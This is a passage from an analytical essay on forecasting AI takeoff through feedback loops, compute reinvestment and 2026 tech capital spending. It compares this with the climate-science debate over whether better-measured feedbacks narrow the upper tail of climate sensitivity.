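All five scenarios approach the same limit, because the strength of the loop affects only how soon capability gets there. But that limit applies to only one research paradigm. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit, which would immediately reduce the hardening and increase R. Burtsev expects that this could produce several bursts of acceleration, each ending as its opportunities ran out. Ord lists other possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, gaps in the available training data and the limits of intelligence itself. These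 ceilings could lie at very different heights, and a takeoff would not necessarily reach the highest.

### Growth spurts

A takeoff can also stall far below any overall ceiling because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. In their example, an AI system depends on two algorithms, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If the system needs both and its total compute is the sum of what each uses, the other algorithm gradually becomes the bottleneck.

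Suppose two algorithms each use half of the compute. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55 per cent of what it was, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A hundredfold improvement raises it 1.98-fold, and no improvement to that algorithm alone can more than double it. A forecaster who watched only the algorithm that AI was improving would see a dramatic acceleration while overall progress was coming to a halt. Rapid overall progress resumes only if AI starts to improve the other algorithm too.

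Low limits on how far individual components can improve have the same effect. In an example from the same paper, low-level code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can improve by at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where they are hard to check, as in designing a new architecture. For this reason, they think growth spurts are likely. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader version of the argument. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* explains that AI progress relies on many components, such as search, computation and storage, and any one that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest.

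The number of AI researchers can also grow beyond how many can usefully work at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to build and test some changes before they can plan the next. Standard growth models instead assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

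Trammell adds a limit on how much research can run in parallel, which better tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the explosion proceeds as in the standard model. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate once without starting a lasting acceleration. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and experimental results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in the limit, though a limit would remain. He still thinks an explosion is probable, but he objects to inferring its timing from past growth rates alone.

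Hardware can hold back a takeoff even when the software loop is strong. Burtsev illustrates this by assuming that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year (0.25 on a natural logarithmic scale). If the world had eight times the compute needed for AGI when AGI arrived, the rapid transition in the table would last ten years instead of 0.45, however fast the software improved. But the growth rate is only illustrative, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the wait would be about two years.

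## Does reinvesting revenue in compute make the upper tail heavier?

A shortage of chips delays a takeoff less if better AI brings in money for more chips. In this loop, called compute reinvestment, a more capable model earns money from customers, or attracts it from investors who expect customers to follow. The laboratory, or a cloud company that rents computers to it, spends the money on chips and data centres, and the new compute raises capability again.

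Extra money buys new chips, so it raises the total stock only gradually. The effect is faster when the stock is already growing fast. At the 3.3-fold annual growth mentioned above, about 70 per cent of all AI chips are less than a year old, so buyers who raised their orders by 10 per cent would have about 7 per cent more compute after a year than they otherwise would. If the stock grew by only 30 per cent a year, they would have about 2 per cent more.

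### When two weak loops sustain each other

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for self-accelerating growth with several connected loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by listing everything that AI progress accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data. A table called the feedback matrix shows how strongly each item speeds up the growth of every item, including itself. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which improvements multiply in each round once their proportions have settled. Growth accelerates by itself if this eigenvalue is above 1. Compute is now part of the loop, so only the remaining outside inputs, such as human researchers, stay fixed.

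In a simplified example with only software and compute, suppose a one per cent gain in either leads to a further 0.5 per cent gain in itself in the next round. Separately, both loops would die out. Now suppose a one per cent gain in either also raises the other by 0.6 per cent, because better software earns money for chips and more chips speed up software research. If both first gain one per cent, each gains 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per cent in the next round, so the combined loop has a strength of 1.1 and sustains itself.

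A gain that starts in software alone takes a while to show this:

| Round | Software gain | Compute gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| 2 | 0.61% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 8 | 1.07% | 1.07% |

The software gain halves in the first round and doesn't pass its original size until the eighth, so someone who measured only the first round would conclude that the loop was fading.

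Cunningham and colleagues show that the eigenvalue condition reduces to a sum, because every route passes through AI capability. If their terms for data are left out, and efficiency and training compute raise capability equally, the sum is

total strength = L + b + b × r × k

L is the strength of the software loop, as before. The budget response, b, is the percentage rise in spending on compute that follows a one per cent rise in either efficiency or training compute. It measures the effect of spending extra money on training compute. The last term measures the effect of spending extra money on compute for research, where k is the share of research effort that comes from compute and r is the returns to research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total is above 1.

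In the example, L and b are both 0.5, so the total is already 1 before counting research compute. The research route adds 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.11, for a total of 1.11. The sum and the eigenvalue differ slightly, but one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulate an economy calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. As in the simpler models, the singularity only marks the point where the model breaks down.

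### Another loop brings another error

Adding a loop moves the estimate of the total closer to 1 and also makes it less certain. Suppose a forecaster puts the software loop at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and expects the economic routes to add 0.25. With normally distributed errors, the chances are:

| Assumption about the economic routes | Chance of a gain above 10 (total from 0.9 to 1) | Chance that the total is 1 or more |
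|---|---|---|
| They add nothing | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| They add exactly 0.25 | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| They add 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.13, independent of the software error | 12% | 8.7% |
| The same, but the two errors always move together | 11% | 17% |

Most of the increase in very large finite gains comes from the added strength. The added uncertainty matters more for the chance of crossing 1, which it raises from 2.7 per cent to between 8.7 and 17 per cent. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, since r affects both the software loop and the research-compute route, and overestimating it would make both look too strong.

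Cunningham and colleagues count five additional elasticities that must be measured to estimate the sum but not to study software alone. These include how strongly capability responds to training compute and data, and how strongly economic output responds to capability. Measuring the software loop precisely would not reduce the errors in these estimates.

### How much money does a better model bring?

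The least certain of the five is how strongly output, or an AI company's budget, responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on this and ask AI labs for data on how their financing costs change as their models improve.

The growth rates they collect do allow a rough estimate of b. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though Anthropic is a notable outlier. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so the product of the two has grown about 13-fold a year. In natural logarithms, revenue has grown by 1.1 a year and the product by 2.6. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, and companies spent a constant share of revenue on compute, b would be 1.1/2.6, or about 0.4.

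Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute supplies the other two thirds of research effort, the research route adds almost 0.3 more. The economic routes then total about 0.7, so a software loop of only 0.3 would bring the whole system to the threshold.

That figure is probably too high, because revenue also grows when more people start using AI that already exists. If better models caused only half the growth, the economic routes would total about 0.35. But Cunningham and colleagues cite survey experiments in which consumers value AI chatbots at far more than AI companies earn from them, so companies may be able to charge more later. This uncertainty could easily determine whether the total is above or below 1.

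### A slow loop behind a fast one

The economic loop has much longer delays than the software loop, so Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calibration. Suppose the software loop returns 0.5 of any gain after three months and the economic loop returns 0.6 of it after 18 months, an assumed time for raising money, getting chips and putting them to work. The total strength is 1.1, but gains take 6.6 years to double. If both loops took three months, gains would double in 1.8 years.

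The speed of growth therefore depends on which loop is stronger. With a total strength of 1.5 and the same delays, gains double in about 11 months if software contributes 1.0 and compute 0.5, and in about 21 months if the contributions are reversed. A two-year forecast leaves time for only one round of the compute loop, so reinvestment has little effect on its fastest outcomes. Ten years leaves time for six rounds, and reinvestment can then have a large effect on the fastest outcomes.

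*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion about the feedback loops in chip technology and chip production. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress accelerates at about 50 per cent with the software loop alone, 75 per cent with better chip technology added, and 90 per cent with automated chip production too. They also expect an intelligence explosion to be less sudden if it needs the chip loops, so adding those loops makes acceleration more likely but mostly adds slower cases.

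The hardware loops also raise the ceiling on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of its use. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, better chip technology by about 6 more, and greater chip production on Earth by about another 5. Once growth is self-sustaining, the top of a capability forecast depends heavily on the ceiling, so the 11 orders of magnitude from hardware could matter more for the upper tail than any change in loop strength.

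More compute can also restart a software loop that has stalled. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to make use of them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. While A is smaller than T, doubling either one doubles capability. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T², so better algorithms add nothing and the software loop stops at this bottleneck. The compute loop becomes twice as strong, because each one per cent of extra compute now raises capability by two per cent. Software improvements count again once T catches up with A.

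Real algorithms are unlikely to depend on scale this sharply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have concentrated on large-scale algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have found different improvements. It is also unsettled how far AI research can speed up without more compute for experiments.

### Who is paying in 2026

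Only spending funded by AI revenue completes the feedback loop. Investment depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so it can arrive before capability improves and stop while capability is still rising. In the growth formula, it belongs mostly to n, the growth of outside inputs. If investors reliably provided more money after each better model, this would also create a feedback loop, and a faster one than revenue does. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by including fundraising, still the laboratories' main source of money, in the budget response.

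The largest cloud and internet companies pay for much of the hardware. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year. Their combined guidance for the full year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the quarter, $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier.

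Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, gives both the spending and free cash flow, the cash a company has left after capital spending. The table uses its figures, except for Alphabet's spending, where Business Standard has a more exact figure.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
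| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Together, the four companies' capital spending exceeded their operating cash by about $26 billion. Operating cash covered roughly seven eighths of that spending, though the share is approximate because Microsoft's figure includes leases. But much of the cash comes from advertising, online shopping and office software, and wasn't necessarily earned by better AI models, so even the spending it covered is only partly a closed loop.

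Cloud sales are closer to what the loop requires. Business Standard reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 per cent in a year to $30.7 billion and Amazon Web Services' rose 39 per cent to $46 billion. These totals include ordinary cloud services, and some of the money comes from AI laboratories spending funds that investors gave them as a bet on future AI.

The companies are also turning to outside finance. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion, and Finance.ua adds that the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan. The Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24) says that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Investors have started to object, and the four big spenders lost about $900 billion in market value after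 publishing their third-quarter results.

### What slows the growth of compute

It takes time to turn money into working compute. Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* attributes the shortfall to outside suppliers that delivered data-centre capacity late. Microsoft's finance chief also expects higher memory and storage costs to drive part of its future spending, so some of the extra money will pay for higher prices instead of more compute. The share of capital spending that goes to short-lived equipment such as processors has risen in a year from half to about three quarters, and Microsoft will have to replace that equipment before long just to keep its compute from shrinking.

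Electricity supply and local politics add further delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Chip factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand mainly raises chip prices until new factories open.

A more basic limit is the size of the economy. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals about 2.5 per cent of the United States' roughly $30 trillion GDP. If it kept growing by 84 per cent a year, it would nearly equal today's GDP after six years. Spending must slow well before then unless AI greatly enlarges the economy, and there is little sign of that so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives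 expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three.

Spending growth may slow sooner. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America estimates the large cloud companies will spend $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be about 57 per cent above the four companies' 2026 guidance, but the true increase is smaller if the bank's estimate covers more than those four.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In this model, capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and the only input to algorithmic research is compute for experiments. Both sources of progress then grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

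They apply this to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, which implies that compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. On this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI reaches this harder milestone later, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

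The evidence for a constant relation between compute and time horizon is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which size varies but training methods stay the same. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. Gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though less so after correcting for how efficiently developers had used the training compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive.

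METR's paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder slowdown because companies would partly make up for scarce compute by investing more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues rule out that acceleration by assuming in their main model that research depends only on compute. They also take future spending from OpenAI's projection and don't let better AI increase it. Their forecast is therefore a guide to what happens if neither feedback loop speeds up progress much, and it can't set a limit on how fast progress could be.

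## Does measuring a feedback better shrink the tail? The dispute in climate science

Each feedback loop in a forecast adds another source of error, so it matters whether measuring a feedback more precisely shrinks the upper tail. Climate scientists have argued over this since 2007 in forecasting climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its preindustrial level and stays there.

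In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity and could not rule out much higher values. Knutti and Hegerl reviewed the evidence a year later and found "disturbingly little progress" in narrowing the range after decades of work. They expected the upper limit to be harder to pin down than the lower one.

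### Why Roe and Baker expected little progress

Without feedback, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds change too. Climate scientists add up these effects in a feedback factor, f, which plays the same part as the loop strength L:

climate sensitivity = 1.2 °C / (1 − f)

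Roe and Baker used a normal curve for f with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which resembles what researchers had found by comparing climate models. In one set of models, water vapour, combined with changes in how temperature falls with height, contributed 0.31 to f (standard deviation 0.04), clouds contributed 0.22 (0.12), and ice and snow contributed 0.09 (0.02). If the errors are independent, the total is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from clouds.

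Roe and Baker found that the formula's heavy-tailed curve mostly fit published estimates that other researchers had reached by a wide variety of methods. From this they concluded that foreseeable improvements in understanding "will not yield large reductions in the envelope of climate sensitivity". They did not expect the range in the next IPCC report to differ much from the one in the 2007 report.

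Their main evidence was that the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C, just above the IPCC's range, hardly changed when they varied the standard deviation of f.

### What Hannart and colleagues objected to

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, accepted the formula and the normal curve but rejected Roe and Baker's conclusion. They pointed out that Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty in the feedback by its standard deviation, but uncertainty in the warming by the probability that it falls within a fixed interval, which isn't a measure of spread.

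The table shows why. It uses Roe and Baker's mean of 0.65 and, like Hannart and colleagues, cuts the normal curve off at f = 1.

| Standard deviation of f | Most likely warming | Middle half of the forecast | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance of more than 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.9 °C | 2.1 to 5.3 °C | 16% | 15% |
| 0.20 | 2.4 °C | 2.4 to 5.1 °C | 19% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 2.7 °C | 2.7 to 4.8 °C | 20% | 8% |
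| 0.10 | 3.0 °C | 2.9 to 4.2 °C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 °C | 3.1 to 3.8 °C | 5% | 0.003% |

Halving the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C of warming almost unchanged, as Roe and Baker found. But the width of the middle half of the forecast nearly halves, from 2.7 to 1.4 °C, and the chance of more than 8 °C falls more than fivefold.

Hannart and colleagues show that a similar pattern must appear for any interval just above the centre of a forecast. The interval has no probability when the uncertainty is zero, and almost none when the uncertainty is enormous, because the probability is then spread so thinly. In between, the interval's probability rises, levels off and falls as the uncertainty grows, and standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.20 happen to lie on the level part. Below 0.10 the probability drops steeply. The spread among the climate models of the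 day suggested a standard deviation of about 0.09, so research might already have reached the steep part.

So Roe and Baker were wrong about the width of the range. They were also wrong to write, in a caption, that the chance of more than about 10 °C of warming is nearly independent of the standard deviation. Under their own formula, that chance is about 9 per cent at a standard deviation of 0.20 and 1 per cent at 0.10.

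They were right about the interval that had worried them, though, and that interval is the one that matters for many purposes. The better measurement only lowers the chance of warming above 4.5 °C from 31 to 20 per cent, a much smaller improvement than the shrinking range suggests. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, concede that the range shrinks "however measured" and explain why so much probability stays above 4.5 °C. As the estimate of f tightens, the peak of the forecast moves to higher temperatures (from 2.4 to 3.0 °C in the table when the standard deviation halves), so probability moves into the middle from both ends.

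### A feedback that changes as the planet warms

The formula also assumes that f is the same at every temperature. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, called this the main flaw. When f is close to 1, the formula predicts a very large warming, and over a very large warming the feedback is unlikely to stay constant. They added one more term:

extra heating = (1 − f) × T / 0.3 + a × T²

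T is the warming in degrees, and a doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. The coefficient a describes how the feedback weakens as the planet warms, or strengthens if a is negative. When a is zero, this is the old formula. When a is positive, the warming at f = 1 is finite and equals the square root of 4/a.

The algebra is right, and nobody disputed it, but its importance depends on the size of a. A 2010 blog post with the same title as the paper, *another look at climate sensitivity*, praised the point as simple and elegant but questioned how much it mattered, since a high sensitivity remains possible if the extra term is small.

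Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, looked up the size of a in published climate simulations. They found twelve values, from −0.063 to 0.060. Four were negative, and negative values make the tail heavier. At a = 0.060, the warming at f = 1 is finite, at about 8 °C, but the whole interval from 4.5 to 8 °C is still not ruled out.

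Roe and Baker overstated their case when they went on to argue that a positive value of *a* would have to be almost ten times larger than this to matter much. Roe and Armour later found that a value of 0.11, less than twice the largest in the simulations, would eliminate the tail above about 8 °C. Making the forecast symmetrical would take a value of 1.2, but a much smaller value can remove the worst outcomes.

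Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) reduced the dispute to two assumptions in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*. The forecast is skewed only if the feedback stays constant as the planet warms and the errors in f have a broad, symmetrical distribution. A narrow distribution wouldn't produce the skew, and neither would a broad one with its long tail on the low side. They also objected to how people were using the 2007 result. In their view, the claim that nobody could determine climate sensitivity had become separated from the technical argument behind it.

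### Why better thermometers don't help

Scientists can also estimate climate sensitivity without a climate model, from the warming that has already happened. Roe and Armour use

climate sensitivity = observed warming × heating from a doubling / (heating so far − heat going into the ocean)

In their data, the observed warming is 0.76 °C, doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre, and the bracketed term is 0.90 watts per square metre. These values give a sensitivity of 3.1 °C. But the bracketed term has a standard deviation of 0.55, and the sensitivity would be 8.0 °C if the term were one standard deviation lower and 1.9 °C if it were one higher.

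Most of this error comes from aerosols, tiny particles from burning fuel and other sources that cool the planet by an uncertain amount. If they have cancelled most of the heating from greenhouse gases, the small remainder caused all the observed warming, so the climate must be very sensitive. The error in the thermometer record is minor by comparison, so measuring temperature better would barely shrink the tail.

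From these observations alone, Roe and Armour put the 5th and 95th percentiles of climate sensitivity at 1.5 and 12.1 °C. The feedback calculation gives 2.1 and 8.6 °C. They argue that the two methods resemble each other because past warming ties the uncertain heating to the uncertain feedbacks, so doubt about one carries over to the other. This also means the spread among climate models can understate the real uncertainty, because the models of the time did not cover the full range of possible aerosol effects. That weakens Hannart and colleagues' suggestion that research had already reached the steep part of the curve.

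Roe and Armour expected further progress on the tail to come from combining several estimates, or from comparing models with observations region by region and over time. Suppose three studies each find f to be 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and their errors are independent. Combining all three reduces the standard deviation to 0.075. The chance of more than 8 °C of warming falls from 5.9 per cent with one study to 1.5 per cent with two and 0.4 per cent with three. If all three share the same error, the second and third studies do not lower that chance at all. Roe and Armour warn that it is very hard to establish objectively that estimates are independent.

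Annan and Hargreaves had already tried this in 2006, as RealClimate's *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007) recounts, by combining twentieth-century observations with evidence from the last ice age. They estimated a sensitivity close to 3 °C, with a high probability that it was below 4.5 °C. This range was much narrower than either set of data could give alone. But RealClimate cautioned that nobody could simply rule out the upper tail, because a moderate sensitivity could not easily explain the extreme warmth of the Eocene, an epoch that ended about 34 million years ago.

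### Calling off the quest

In *Call Off the Quest* (2007), a commentary on Roe and Baker's paper in the same issue of *Science*, Myles Allen and David Frame argued that policy shouldn't wait for an upper limit that is so hard to find. Governments could set a target for the concentration of carbon dioxide and lower it later if the planet turned out to be sensitive. Allen and Frame also doubted that present data could be used to learn much about extreme warming, because a world 4 °C warmer would be so unlike today's that it is hard to tell where the warming would stop.

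RealClimate agreed that policy should adapt but objected to the suggestion that it could always be tightened later. By the time the data show a high sensitivity, much of the warming may be unavoidable, and a late correction is expensive. The plan therefore works only if observers can learn about the tail fast enough to act on what they find.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the most pessimistic answer. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that no finite amount of data can make an extreme outcome safe to ignore if the forecaster doesn't know the spread of possible outcomes in advance. The argument, often called the dismal theorem, runs as follows:

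1. Let Y be the logarithm of society's future consumption after climate damage, relative to today's. In the simplest version, Y follows a normal curve with a known mean but an unknown standard deviation, s.
2. Before seeing data, the forecaster gives each value of s a weight in proportion to 1/s^k. Large values get little weight, but none is impossible.
3. The forecaster then sees n past outcomes and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
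4. To forecast Y, the forecaster averages over the values of s that remain possible. Far from the centre the largest values dominate the average, so the density of Y no longer falls exponentially. It falls as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k.
5. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poorer society, and in the model its value grows exponentially as Y falls. An exponential outgrows any power, so the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

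More data raises n and makes the tail fall off more steeply, but it still follows a power law. Under a cost-benefit analysis, it would then be worth paying almost anything today to guarantee a little future consumption.

Step 4 is the part that matters for forecasting. More data removes almost all the probability in the tail, though it doesn't change the tail's form. If the forecaster knew s, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean would be about 3 in 10 million. After ten observations and with k at 1, the forecaster has to put that chance nearly 1,000 times higher than if s were known. After 100 observations, it is only about four times higher. For outcomes more than ten standard deviations above the mean, the chance after 100 observations is still millions of times higher than if s were known, but it is only around 1 in 20 million billion.

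An event that improbable matters only if the loss it causes has no limit, and most objections to the theorem begin by questioning whether it does. Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, stressed that the loss is infinite only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on society's aversion to risk. Costello and colleagues (2010) showed that the loss becomes finite if the temperature distribution is cut off at some high value, and infinite temperatures are physically impossible.

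Weitzman anticipated this objection in the original paper. Even with a firm upper limit on temperature, he argued, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do, so the loss is still unlimited for practical purposes. To get a finite answer, he had to assume a value for the survival of civilisation, and the answer depended heavily on that assumption. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular formulation of them.

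### Learning about the tail before the centre

Weitzman thought extreme outcomes were hard to learn about because they are rare. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, found that this can be wrong because ordinary observations are also evidence against an extreme climate. If the true sensitivity is moderate, there will be years of moderate warming that would be unlikely on a very sensitive planet. The tail also starts with little probability, so few such years are needed to make it negligible.

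Kelly and Tan tested this in a model of the world economy. A planner starts with a normal distribution for the climate feedback, which gives climate sensitivity a mean of 2.76 °C and a heavy upper tail. Every year the planner observes the global temperature, which varies randomly with the weather, and updates the forecast. They count the tail as ruled out when the planner can reject every sensitivity above 4.26 °C with high confidence.

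If the true sensitivity is moderate, the planner can rule out an extreme one with 99 per cent confidence in less than a decade. Reaching 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 17 years, averaged over all the sensitivities the planner initially thinks possible. Locating the true value to within 5 per cent takes much longer, between 50 and 100 years.

Learning is slower if climate sensitivity is high, because the data must first move the estimate up from its moderate starting point and then distinguish high from very high. This is also the case in which an early warning would be most valuable.

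The prospect of learning also roughly halves the cut in current emissions that the heavy tail justifies, from 38 per cent to about 19 per cent below what a planner who knows the sensitivity would emit. Hwang, Reynès and Tol, in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, reach a similar result in a different model, where the possibility of learning offsets part of the tail's effect on policy.

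Kelly and Tan's results are consistent with Weitzman's mathematics. In their model too, the tail eventually falls more slowly than an exponential, however long the planner observes the climate. But they follow Costello and colleagues in capping the temperature. Under a cap, the planner cares about how much probability is in the tail, and that probability shrinks quickly.

Their timescale is harder to believe. In their model, the planner knows exactly how much heat greenhouse gases add, and only weather obscures the signal. In reality, aerosols made that heating the largest source of error. The record also doesn't show the tail disappearing in a decade or two. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) noted that the likely range had stalled at 1.5 to 4.5 °C for more than 35 years. Kelly and Tan are probably right about the order in which things become clear, but their timescale holds only if an observer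 can measure the input to the feedback as well as the output.

### How new evidence can widen a range

In its 2013 report, the IPCC widened its 2007 range by lowering the bottom from 2 to 1.5 °C, partly because of new estimates of past heating and a longer temperature record. It left the top at 4.5 °C. Roe and Baker's prediction about the next report was correct, although the change came at the lower end, where their theory expected less uncertainty.

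A forecaster who trusts the model and knows the size of the measurement errors should expect new data to narrow the estimate of f on average. But a single result can widen it, for example if it is surprising. Suppose nine past observations imply a standard deviation of 1 and the tenth is five standard deviations from their mean. Including it raises the estimated standard deviation to 1.8, because the forecaster has learned that the process varies more than it seemed to.

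Researchers can also discover a feedback they had left out. Weitzman, for example, averaged 22 published studies and took them to imply a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C. Those studies did not include the carbon dioxide and methane that warming itself releases from soils and permafrost. Using an estimate that these releases add 0.067 to the feedback factor, he moved the 5 per cent mark from 7 to 11.5 °C and the 1 per cent mark from 10 to 22.6 °C. Weitzman called the resulting tail probabilities "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but the arithmetic is correct.

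More detailed models can have the same effect. The generation of climate models released around 2020 had sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and 10 of the 27 in one survey were above 4.5 °C. Anyone who treated the models' spread as the forecast would have concluded that the tail was growing.

### What narrowed the range

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, found the opposite by following the course that Roe and Armour had recommended. (Armour was one of the authors, as were Annan, Hargreaves, Knutti and Hegerl.) They did not treat the sensitivities of climate models as a sample of the truth. They combined three kinds of evidence whose errors are largely independent:

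- Studies of the individual feedbacks, especially clouds, using satellite observations and detailed simulations.
- The warming since the nineteenth century.
- Past climates, above all the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

All three made a sensitivity below 2 °C hard to defend. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C came from the ice age, because a very sensitive planet should have been colder then than the geological record indicates. The combined estimate had a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90 per cent range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. Sherwood and colleagues then varied the assumptions, including the starting probabilities and the treatment of hard-to-quantify errors. The upper end of the 90 per cent range rose as high as 5.7 °C, so it remained the part of the estimate that depended most on judgement.

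The IPCC's 2021 report drew on much of the same evidence. It gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, half as wide as in 2013, and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

The IPCC judged that research had cut the uncertainty in the cloud feedback by about half since 2013. In Roe and Baker's framework, with the feedback estimates given earlier, halving the cloud error alone lowers the standard deviation of the total feedback from 0.13 to 0.075 and the chance of warming above 4.5 °C from 19 to 6.5 per cent. This settles part of the old dispute, because better measurement did shrink the tail, as Hannart and colleagues had said it would.

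But the top of the temperature range fell by only half a degree, while the bottom rose by one degree. Translated into feedback factors, the likely range narrowed from 0.20–0.73 in 2013 to 0.52–0.70 in 2021, which removed two thirds of the uncertainty about f. Roe and Baker's lopsided formula predicts this sort of result.

It also took evidence from large temperature changes in the planet's past, which left a record of how strongly the climate responds. A forecaster can't produce that kind of evidence on demand, and AI research has no completed takeoff to examine.

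Work since 2024 has produced evidence against both high and low estimates of climate sensitivity. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum Pattern Effects Reduce Climate Sensitivity Estimates*, corrected the ice-age evidence to account for where on the globe the cooling occurred. Combining this with the other evidence gave a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C, lowering the top of the 2020 estimate by more than half a degree. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) found that models with a low sensitivity fail to reproduce the growing gap, tracked by satellites since 2001, between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off.

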